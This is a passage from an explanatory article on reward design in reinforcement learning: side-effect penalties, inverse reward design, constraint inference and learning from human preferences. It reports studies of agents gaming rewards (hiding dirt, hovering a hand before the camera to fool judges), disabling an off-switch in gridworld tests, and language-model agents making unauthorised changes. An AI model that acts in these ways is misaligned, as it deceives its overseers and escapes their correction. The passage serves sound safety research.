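The agent can hold only one unit, so no unit counts twice, and adding all four gives the identity. For the second agent, the totals are 3 = 2 + 1. For the first, Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2, but a final count of 23 implies a rise of three, so one of those figures seems to be off by one.

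Therefore, if a designer stops every attempt before the cost can exceed some number *K*, the true reward for each attempt, not just the average, is at least the rise in the sensor count minus *K*. Osei did not test this stricter version, and an agent that does nothing would also satisfy it.

The identity also implies that the sensor total minus twice the cost equals the true reward minus the cost. Osei stresses that the agent never received the true reward, but the penalty in effect supplied it, with an extra deduction for cheating. This was possible because Osei already knew both exploits when writing the cost. If the agent could also smear dirt until the sensor missed it, the sensor count would rise without adding to the cost, and the identity would fail.

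The comparison between the agents is also uneven. The second agent had 300 more attempts, and half of each batch of its training data came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations seem to have mattered a lot. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. The penalty meant that hiding dirt no longer increased the agent's reward, but the agent still had to discover the long sequence of steps that ends at the bin.

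Even with this help, the agent did not entirely stop cheating. Osei writes that it neither hid nor abandoned dirt after training, but a cost of 1 with no covering means that it finished still holding a unit of dirt. Discounting may have contributed, because each step of delay in training made a reward or penalty count 5% less. A 2-point penalty that came 14 steps after a pickup therefore counted slightly less than the point the pickup had earned. Both agents also trained and took their final test on a single layout, so nobody knows whether the repair would work in another room.

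### What designers have to tell a walking robot

Robotics engineers routinely write many such penalties. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the full reward for a small humanoid that a person steers remotely. Only two of the reward's 16 terms describe the task, which is to move and turn at the commanded speeds. The other 14 describe how to do it. The right-hand column below restates them as instructions that a person would rarely need.

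| Term | Weight | In ordinary words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the commanded speed | +2.0 | (the task) |
| Match the commanded turn | +1.0 | (the task) |
| Foot clearance | +1.0 | Lift your feet |
| Gait | +0.75 | Step in a regular rhythm |
| Contact by arms, body or head | −10 | Don't fall over |
| Joint beyond its limit | −10 | Don't bend a joint further than it goes |
| Tilt of the body | −5 | Stay upright |
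| Tilt of the feet | −5 | Put your feet down flat |
| Rocking of the body | −2 | Don't sway |
| Foot moving while on the ground | −2 | Don't slide your feet |
| Change between commands to the joints | −0.15 | Move smoothly |
| Size of those commands | −0.125 | Don't make bigger movements than you need |
| Joints away from their usual pose | −0.125 | Hold yourself normally |
| Joint torque | −0.002 | Don't strain |
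| Joint speed | −0.002 | Don't rush your limbs |
| Joint acceleration | −0.000025 | Don't jerk them |

The size of a weight doesn't show how important its term is, because the terms have different units. Even a weight of −0.002 on torque can add up to a large penalty if the motors apply high torque at every step.

Other teams list different constraints. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) deducts 200 when a failure ends the attempt. It also penalises stamping, defined as a vertical force on the feet above 500 newtons, and stumbling, defined as a sideways force on a foot more than five times the vertical force. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot with an arm, explains the purpose of each term beside its formula. One term is meant to stop the body from rocking, and another to stop a planted foot from moving. These designers can draw on decades of earlier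 failures, whereas Karl Sims changed his creatures' score only after he saw them fall.

Two recent projects faced almost the same problem as the owner of the boxes. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot carries two loose, stacked boxes. It earns reward for keeping each box aligned and loses 150 points the first time the bottom box falls and 100 the first time the top one does. After a drop, the continuous rewards tied to that box stop so that the robot can keep learning to walk. In another part of the training, a drop ends the attempt.

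*FMP* (2026) trains a humanoid to pick up a box about 35 cm across and carry it up to two metres. The attempt ends if the box lands faster than 1 metre per second, the speed it would reach after falling about 5 cm. The attempt also ends if the robot presses the box against the ground with its torso or hips. Together, these rules forbid throwing the box and falling over with it.

Ending an attempt also acts as a penalty, equal to the reward the robot could still have earned. It is therefore a weak deterrent near the end of the task, which is when a robot delivering several loads would fall over.

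*FMP* has another rule, which ends the attempt if the robot's pelvis height, lean or joint positions, or the box's position relative to its body, go outside the range found in a set of recorded movements, with some margin. This would catch many strange postures without anyone having to foresee them, but it would also stop a good method that was missing from the recordings.

Long lists of reward terms are hard to balance. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025), which describes training a soft robot to lift boxes in its arms, reports difficulty finding reward terms that led to stable grasps. One reason was that learning algorithms tend to settle on undesirable solutions, which the paper calls reward hacking.

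### Hints that don't change the goal

Designers also add rewards simply to help a robot learn, and these can create new loopholes. The simulated butter robot stopped just short of the plate because it kept earning points for being close. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this by rewarding progress instead of position. The designer gives every state *s* a number φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher the more promising the state is. A move from *s* to *s*′ then earns a bonus of

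*F* = γφ(*s*′) − φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which future rewards shrink at each step. Osei used such a bonus to guide the cleaning agent towards dirt and then to the bin, citing a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that it leaves the best policy unchanged whatever potential the designer picks.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to B in metres, and the robot starts 10 metres away. Walking straight there earns 10 points. Walking 4 metres forward, 3 back and 9 forward earns 4 − 3 + 9, which is also 10. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes, and going in circles adds nothing. For the guarantee to hold, the potential must have the same value at the end of every attempt, normally zero. Otherwise the robot might earn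 more by stopping somewhere with a high potential.

Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it can't supply a missing condition. A robot that falls over onto B gets the same 10 points as one that walks there. The gait and foot-clearance terms in the humanoid's table don't have the form of shaping terms, and they do change which policy is best, as their designers intended.

### Penalising side effects in general

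Even a long list of penalties omits whatever its designer didn't think of. Amodei and colleagues, in their example of a robot with a vase in its way, therefore suggested penalising "change to the environment" in general. People have already arranged the world more or less as they like it, so an accidental change is more likely to do harm than good.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes several difficulties with its proposal to penalise robots for side effects. A robot penalised for any change from the starting state will try to stop other people from changing things too. A designer could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. The paper also considers penalising a robot's influence over its environment. However, one standard measure counts control of a button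 that cuts off power to a million homes as only a single bit of influence, and a robot penalised for influence might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the idea into a formula by measuring how many options a robot destroys. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) measure how easily the robot can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if the robot is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if it needs some steps. *Relative reachability* compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s*′, which might be the starting state or the state that would have resulted from doing nothing:

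*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × the sum over all states *y* of max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

where *N* is the number of states. At each step, the robot receives its ordinary reward minus β times this penalty, and the designer chooses β.

A simplified version of the box example illustrates the formula. Each state records only whether each of the four fragile boxes is intact and whether the robot is upright, so there are 2⁵ = 32 states. An upright robot with four intact boxes can reach all of them, because it can still break any of the boxes or fall over. If it has broken all four boxes but is still standing, it can reach two states. Once it has fallen, it can reach only its current state. In the last column, the penalty is applied once, at the end, with β = 2.

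| Plan | States still reachable | Penalty | Original score | Score with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry all ten | 32 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Throw all ten | 2 | 0.94 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Topple over with all ten | 1 | 0.97 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| Carry the fragile four, throw six | 32 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Carry the fragile four, topple with six | 1 | 0.97 | 8.6 | 6.7 |

The winning plan is the same as after the owner's two separate repairs, but this time nobody had to mention breakage or falling. The owner still has to choose β, and toppling with everything wins again if β is below about 1.34. The formula also penalizes later damage much less. Breaking the first fragile box removes half the states, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking the fourth adds only 0.06.

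A simpler penalty, based on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, fails in a gridworld where the agent must push a box out of its way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will stay forever, or sideways, which takes slightly longer. Neither push can be exactly undone, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so both receive the maximum penalty. The agent therefore takes the quicker route and pushes the box into the corner. With relative reachability, pushing the box into the corner receives a larger penalty because it rules out more future positions, so the agent pushes the box sideways.

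### The vase on the conveyor belt

The baseline was harder to choose than the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as the baseline in a gridworld sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Agents with a relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt, because letting the customer eat it would have made some states unreachable.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing solves this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this comparison causes a problem in another gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. With five of the eight penalties tested, the agent rescued the vase,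 collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is safely off the belt, the next comparison begins with it there, and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. They combined this *stepwise* baseline with a new measure, *attainable utility preservation*. The designer picks some auxiliary rewards, which can be random. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most that the agent could earn in the long run under auxiliary reward *i* if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

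*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × [sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|] / [sum over *i* of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)].

The reasoning is that broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer meant to write down. In a gridworld where a crate could get stuck in a corner, five random rewards were enough to keep the agent from jamming it there.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes more able to earn every kind of reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. The tests included this case:

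| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

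The table makes the new measure look somewhat better than it is. The version of relative reachability tested used the older baseline and counted only losses, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their design choices. Their own agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test.

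### Larger tests and remaining problems

The stepwise baseline also has a flaw. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside with the door open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so letting the vase break adds no further penalty. The agent therefore has no incentive to close the door, even though offsetting is desirable in this case.

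Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues had already mentioned a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash at any moment, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. The box robot could have the same problem. If "doing nothing" means letting its motors go slack, the crockery in its arms would break anyway, so throwing it would add no penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that safe baselines for continuous control tasks were an open problem, and that no baseline yet prevented bad offsetting while allowing good offsetting. They added that some side effects are harmless or even welcome, so penalizing impact by its size still requires some notion of value.

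The 2020 proposal by Krakovna and colleagues rewards an agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, counting only those it could have done if it had stayed idle. The exact version of the method avoided every side effect in four small gridworlds but ran out of memory on a fifth, which had three boxes and three coins. In that gridworld, an agent using a neural network to approximate the method caused 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty for side effects.

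Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the attainable utility preservation penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. They used only one auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. On four tasks, the penalty reduced side effects to between 28% and about 75% of the level without it. The penalised agent earned more reward than an unpenalised one on two tasks, about the same on one and less on the other.

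A crude penalty for every changed cell prevented more damage on two of the tasks. But in the task where new cells appeared at random, it usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward. Attainable utility preservation failed similarly when the researchers set its penalty too high, because the agent stopped moving.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out when it makes sense to preserve options at all. They considered an agent that doesn't know its true objective but has a fixed chance *p* of learning it at each step. Until then, it does best by maximising

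(1 − *p*) × (expected reward now) + *p* × (expected value of what it could still achieve once it knew).

An owner who expects to correct her robot's score has good reason to want the robot's options kept open, because a fallen robot can't carry out the corrected task. If she will never correct the score, *p* is zero and the second term disappears. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that tries to preserve its own options might prevent people from correcting it.

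Researchers still use modest forms of these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only losses, the variant that failed the off-switch test in 2019. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did favours for one another, sometimes harming an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the harm rate among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the overall rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

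An office assistant has a narrower job than a household robot, so its designers can list what it may change and treat any other change as damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and found that language models made an unauthorised change in 12.8% of the runs in which they met the goal.

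## Experiments with constraints learned from people

Nobody could list everything that a household robot might change, so some researchers have tried to infer the missing conditions from evidence that people already provide, such as the scoring rules they write, how they do a job themselves, how they leave a room, and their opinions of a robot's actions. A robot needs a model of how people behave to interpret this evidence, and the accuracy of that model limits the accuracy of its conclusions.

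### What a written score implies

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer has some test environment in mind and tends to pick a reward that produces good behaviour there. In symbols,

P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × E[*w*\* · φ(ξ)]).

Here *w̃* holds the weights in the written reward, *w*\* holds the weights in the true one, and *M* is the test environment. A robot that optimises *w̃* follows some path ξ through *M*, and φ(ξ) counts the things along it that might matter, such as squares of grass crossed. The expectation is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule inverts the formula to give the probability of each possible true reward.

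Suppose the owner of the box robot wrote her original score after testing it only with sturdy boxes. Nothing broke, so a penalty for breakage would not have changed any result she saw, and its absence from her score is no evidence that she would not want one. If the penalty for each broken box is equally likely to be 0 or 3 points, throwing all ten boxes scores either 9.5 or −2.5, for an average of 3.5. Carrying all ten scores 7.0 either way, so the robot should carry them.

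With ten sturdy boxes, toppling with the whole load scored highest, so the robot would have fallen over in the owner's test. The method assumes she wouldn't have kept a score that made the robot do something she disliked. The robot would therefore conclude that falling is acceptable and choose to carry the four fragile boxes and topple with the other six, for 8.6 points. That conclusion would be wrong if the owner had read only the final count without watching the test.

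Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over the possible rewards leads to the same plan as being certain of the average reward, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect. If the robot gave the 3-point penalty only a 10% chance, the average penalty would be 0.3 points per box, and throwing everything would be worth 8.3 on average, which beats carrying. The researchers therefore had their robot sample possible rewards and plan for the worst of them. In the box example, throwing is worth −2.5 under the worst reward.

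"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer expects dirt, grass and a target, and she writes a reward that sends the robot quickly to the target and keeps it off the grass. Her test map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then runs on maps with 5% lava, which she never considered. A robot that takes the reward literally has no reason to avoid the lava. A robot using inverse reward design can't tell what lava is worth, because any value would have produced the same behaviour on the test map. It plans for the worst case and so goes round the lava.

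This worked reliably when the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no indicator for lava. It did about as well when the designer fitted her reward directly to those readings. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that covered only the three expected terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robot had to reason from terrain that the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to work out how uncertain the reward was.

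The same caution keeps the robot away from good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and they expected that robots would need to ask the designer questions. If the box robot had to either throw everything or carry everything, it would benefit from asking first whether breakage mattered. It would earn 9.5 by throwing if breakage didn't matter and 7.0 by carrying if it did. That averages 8.25, compared with 7.0 for carrying without asking.

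*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that helps a designer improve a reward function. The program looks for new environments that would reveal the most about the true reward, which tend to be ones where the current reward fails, and asks the designer to revise it. In a simplified driving task, a car had to merge into the leftmost lane past obstacles and other cars moving at constant speed. The method improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments faster than waiting for failures to occur. For the box robot, the program might suggest a test with a fragile box, but only if its simulator included boxes that could break.

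Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test human designers, and later evidence about designers is mixed at best. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts writing rewards. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each situation, but a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over a whole run, so their rewards specified the wrong task. They also fitted their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. These mistakes are systematic, whereas inverse reward design assumes that designers' errors are roughly random.

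Helping designers make fewer mistakes may be easier than modelling the mistakes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a measure of how well a proposed reward agrees with a person's preferences among sample runs. In a study with 11 people, access to this measure raised by 41% the rate at which they chose rewards that trained good policies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) continues the idea of planning for the worst. It trains a policy against all plausible rewards, meaning those that correlate well enough with the true one.

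### What workers avoid doing

A robot can also learn from people who do the job themselves. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. This is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. If every outcome were worth zero, for example, anything a person did would be optimal.

Most methods therefore assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the usual version, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out, the probability of a course of action is proportional to *e* raised to its total reward. Suppose a worker may either carry all ten boxes, for a score of 7.0, or throw them, for 9.5. She would then carry them with probability

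*e*^7.0 / (*e*^7.0 + *e*^9.5) ≈ 7.6%.

Three carries in a row would have a probability of about 0.0004 if throwing were allowed and 1 if it were forbidden, so a ban is a much better explanation.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The robot knows the reward and has recordings of people doing the task. It then proceeds as follows:

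1. Work out how often people would do each thing if nothing were off limits.
2. Among the things that nobody in the recordings did, forbid the one that people would have done most often.
3. Repeat the calculation with that ban in place, and stop when another ban would barely improve the fit.

The stopping rule matters because the best fit of all comes from banning everything that the recordings don't contain.

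The table shows the algorithm applied to a worker who could have used any of the five plans for moving the boxes but always carried all ten. Each percentage is the share of runs that a ban would rule out.

| Round | Ban on breaking boxes | Ban on falling over | Ban on throwing | Ban adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 43% | Breaking boxes |
| 2 | (in force) | 47% | 43% | Falling over |
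| 3 | (in force) | (in force) | 82% | Throwing |

The first two bans are exactly the owner's unstated constraints, and nobody had to write them down, though the robot must be able to recognise a broken box and a fall. The third ban also covers sturdy boxes, so it rules out carrying four boxes and throwing six, which the owner might have welcomed. Changing the stopping rule wouldn't help, because the third ban improves the fit more than the second does.

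Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found most of the hidden constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the algorithm matched the demonstrations closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist.

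The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward from people crossing the empty space, then divided the floor into one-foot squares and ran the algorithm on the walks around the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three empty squares.

Two requirements limit the method. The robot can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one recording of a worker dropping a fragile box would stop the robot from learning that breakage is forbidden. The robot must also already know the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour. Researchers therefore usually take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the recordings.

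Later methods, beginning with *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), build on Scobee and Sastry's formulation. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a version that alternates between two optimisations. One trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can within the current constraint. The other adjusts the constraint to forbid situations that the policy reaches and the experts don't. A box robot would start by toppling over with its load. The constraint would then grow to forbid lying on the floor, the robot would try throwing the boxes, and the constraint would grow again. Karl Sims did something similar by hand when he saw his creatures fall over, but he used his own judgement instead of a comparison with experts.

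Some of this work has moved beyond small simulated worlds. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reports tests on simulated vehicles and on a real robot arm with seven joints, and warns that existing methods may need many demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, still used benchmark tasks. To counter the tendency to forbid too much, their algorithm weighs caution against the chance of much higher reward from steps that may be unsafe. Researchers have also applied inference from behaviour to language models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes learning a reward from examples of human writing, without asking anyone to compare answers, and using it to improve a model.

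The inference is weakest in its assumption about how people choose. If the worker's choices depended half as strongly on the score, she would carry the boxes 22% of the time, and three carries in a row would have a probability of about 1%. The robot would still conclude that throwing is probably forbidden, but with much less certainty. A worker with a bad shoulder would carry every box whatever the rules were, and someone paid by the hour has no reason to save 250 seconds. In both cases the robot would infer a ban that doesn't exist, and more recordings of the same worker would make it more confident.

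Stuart Russell, who developed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, told Quanta Magazine that human behaviour is so far from rational that it could be very hard to reconstruct people's true preferences from it, and that those preferences change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) partly relaxes the assumption that people act rationally by studying a person who is still learning the task while the observer watches. A new worker might carry boxes for a week before discovering that throwing them is faster, and an observer who took her for an expert would wrongly conclude that she preferred to carry them.

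### What an unbroken vase shows

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue that even when a robot has no recordings of people, the state of a room they have been using is evidence of what they want. If a fragile vase in the middle of the floor is still intact, whoever lives there has probably taken care not to knock it over.

Their algorithm considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the room as it is now. For each possible set of preferences θ, it adds up the probabilities of those sequences:

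*p*(*s*₀ | θ) = sum over all histories that end in *s*₀ of *p*(history | θ),

where *s*₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room. It assumes the same kind of imperfect but sensible person as the methods that learn from recordings, and it looks for the θ that makes *s*₀ most likely.

The evidence is stronger when people had more chances to cause damage. Suppose a careless person has a 20% chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room, and a careful person never breaks it. The vase has only about an 11% chance of surviving ten crossings by the careless person, so finding it intact favours the careful one by about nine to one. If nobody's route goes near the vase, it would be intact in either case, so its condition isn't evidence of care.

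Shah and colleagues added the inferred preferences to a reward that left something out, and compared the result with relative reachability, which penalizes destroying options. The table gives their results when the robot knew where the person had started.

| Gridworld | What the robot should do | Written reward alone | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
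| Vase in the way | Walk round it | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Moving toy train | Avoid stepping on it | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Apple trees and a basket with two apples | Pick more apples | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Train that runs on batteries | Replace the battery, though the reward doesn't mention the train | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Vase far from the person's route | Walk round it | Failed | Passed | Failed |

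In the battery world, a penalty for side effects discourages the robot from using up a battery. The new algorithm infers that the person wanted the train to run, because one battery is gone and the train is still running. It can therefore tell welcome side effects from unwelcome ones, which a general penalty for change can't do.

The distant vase shows the limit of the approach. The person had no reason to pass it, so the robot learned nothing about it and walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where the person had started. It then considered every possible starting point, and because some of the routes passed the vase, it avoided the vase.

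The robot must also assume how long the person has been acting. If it overestimates the time, it still learns what to avoid, because an object that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that the person took care not to break it. But it gets worse at learning what to do. For example, if the robot assumes that the person has been acting for 100 steps, two apples in a basket suggest that the person hardly cared about apples.

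Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. The robot knew exactly how its world worked, and the researchers had chosen the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues trained neural networks to simulate human actions backwards, so their algorithm no longer had to enumerate every possible past. In a physics simulator, which is far more realistic than a gridworld but far less so than a real kitchen, the algorithm reproduced a particular skill from a single state in an expert's performance of it.

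Real rooms also contain things that nobody chose. A cracked tile may have gone unrepaired for years because repairs are expensive, and a robot could wrongly infer that the owner doesn't mind cracked tiles. Shah and colleagues mention the reverse case, that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer this preference from their actions. The same problem arises when an owner's ten boxes of crockery have just arrived from the shop. The crockery is intact, but she has never handled it, so its condition isn't evidence of how she wants the robot to treat it.

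### Judges in place of a formula

It is often easier to recognise a good result than to describe one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this to train agents without a written reward. Three processes run side by side:

- The agent practises and learns from the rewards that a neural network predicts.
- A person watches pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
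- The network adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the chance that the person prefers the first is

*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

This rule also described the worker's choice between carrying and throwing. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under these assumptions, an owner who values carrying all ten boxes at 7.0 and throwing them at 5.5, after breakages, would pick carrying about 79% of the time.

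On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. On a task with a four-legged robot, human judges did better than a program that ranked clips by the true reward. The researchers had asked the judges to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and this was more useful than the true reward's small bonus for staying upright. A judge could supply one of the box owner's missing conditions in the same way.

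Researchers also used the method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick and got a less elegant backflip.

A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the human judges into thinking it was holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture so that the judges could gauge depth.

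A learned reward replaces the designer's formula with a network's estimate of what a judge will prefer, so the specification problem moves into the judge's feedback. The owner doesn't have to list her conditions in advance, but she has to notice when the robot breaks one. If she watches clips of closed boxes arriving at B, she can't see that the crockery inside is broken, and she will probably prefer the faster clip. The condition that the crockery stay intact is then missing from the learned reward, as it was from her original score.

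Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for applying too much torque at the joints from the benchmark tasks because a person watching a video can't see torque. The assumption that judges make random errors doesn't cover this kind of problem. Random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but a misleading camera angle biases every judge in the same direction, so collecting more comparisons reinforces the network's error.

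### Errors that appear only under optimisation

Even perfect judges can't compare every possible clip, so the network has to extrapolate to behaviour they have never seen. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Collecting comparisons throughout training usually prevents this, because the judges see the strange behaviour and mark it down. Krakovna and colleagues likewise recommend further feedback to correct an agent that exploits the network's errors.

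Ordinary tests of a reward model can easily miss the problem. Suppose a network has learned from 990 clips of a box being carried and 10 of a box being thrown. If it rates every throw too highly and every carry correctly, it is wrong about only 1% of the clips. But a robot that optimises the network's predictions will throw every time, so the network will be wrong about everything the robot does. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a low enough error on the test data guarantees a good policy, but warns that an error that merely looks low may not, mainly because optimisation changes which situations occur.

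*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a learned reward as

*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*,

where *q* is how acceptable an output really is, *s* is some irrelevant feature that judges happened to favour, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose that α is 0.6 and *s* measures how brisk the robot looks. A careful carry with *q* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.2 scores 0.50, while a throw with *q* = 0.4 and *s* = 1 scores 0.64. The throw wins, although acceptability has the larger weight. The paper includes a small example in which training on human feedback lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs, even though the learned reward looked accurate beforehand.

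People also tend to reward progress, which can help or hurt training. Christiano and colleagues trained agents with 1,400 comparisons generated by a program, and these did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the network had learned to reward whatever usually comes before success, which makes learning easier. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that rewarding intermediate steps can also be disastrous. In its main example, even a little reward for an intermediate step can make it best for the agent to stay at that step forever, because finishing the task would take a long time and earn nothing along the way. The simulated butter robot that stopped just short of the plate had this problem with a hand-written reward.

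Learning from human judgements has gone further beyond small simulated worlds than the other methods, because developers have used it widely to train language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how developers now build rewards from human annotations, labels from other AI systems and automatic checks.

### What judges can't see

In robotics, language models have also begun to design rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as a short program, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the reward after feedback on the result. Some systems get that feedback from a benchmark's score, and others from a model that looks at images of the robot.

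Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether they had completed the task. The table shows how closely these ratings agreed in ranking with the benchmarks' own scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-World | An arm pushes, opens or picks up objects | 0.78 |
| Assistax | A robot helps a patient, for example by scratching an itch | 0.36 |
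| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 0.26 |

A viewer can easily see in a video whether a drawer is open, but not whether a robot is scratching an arm gently. One policy scored well on the benchmark's scratching reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes, task descriptions usually state the goal but leave out much of how to achieve it.

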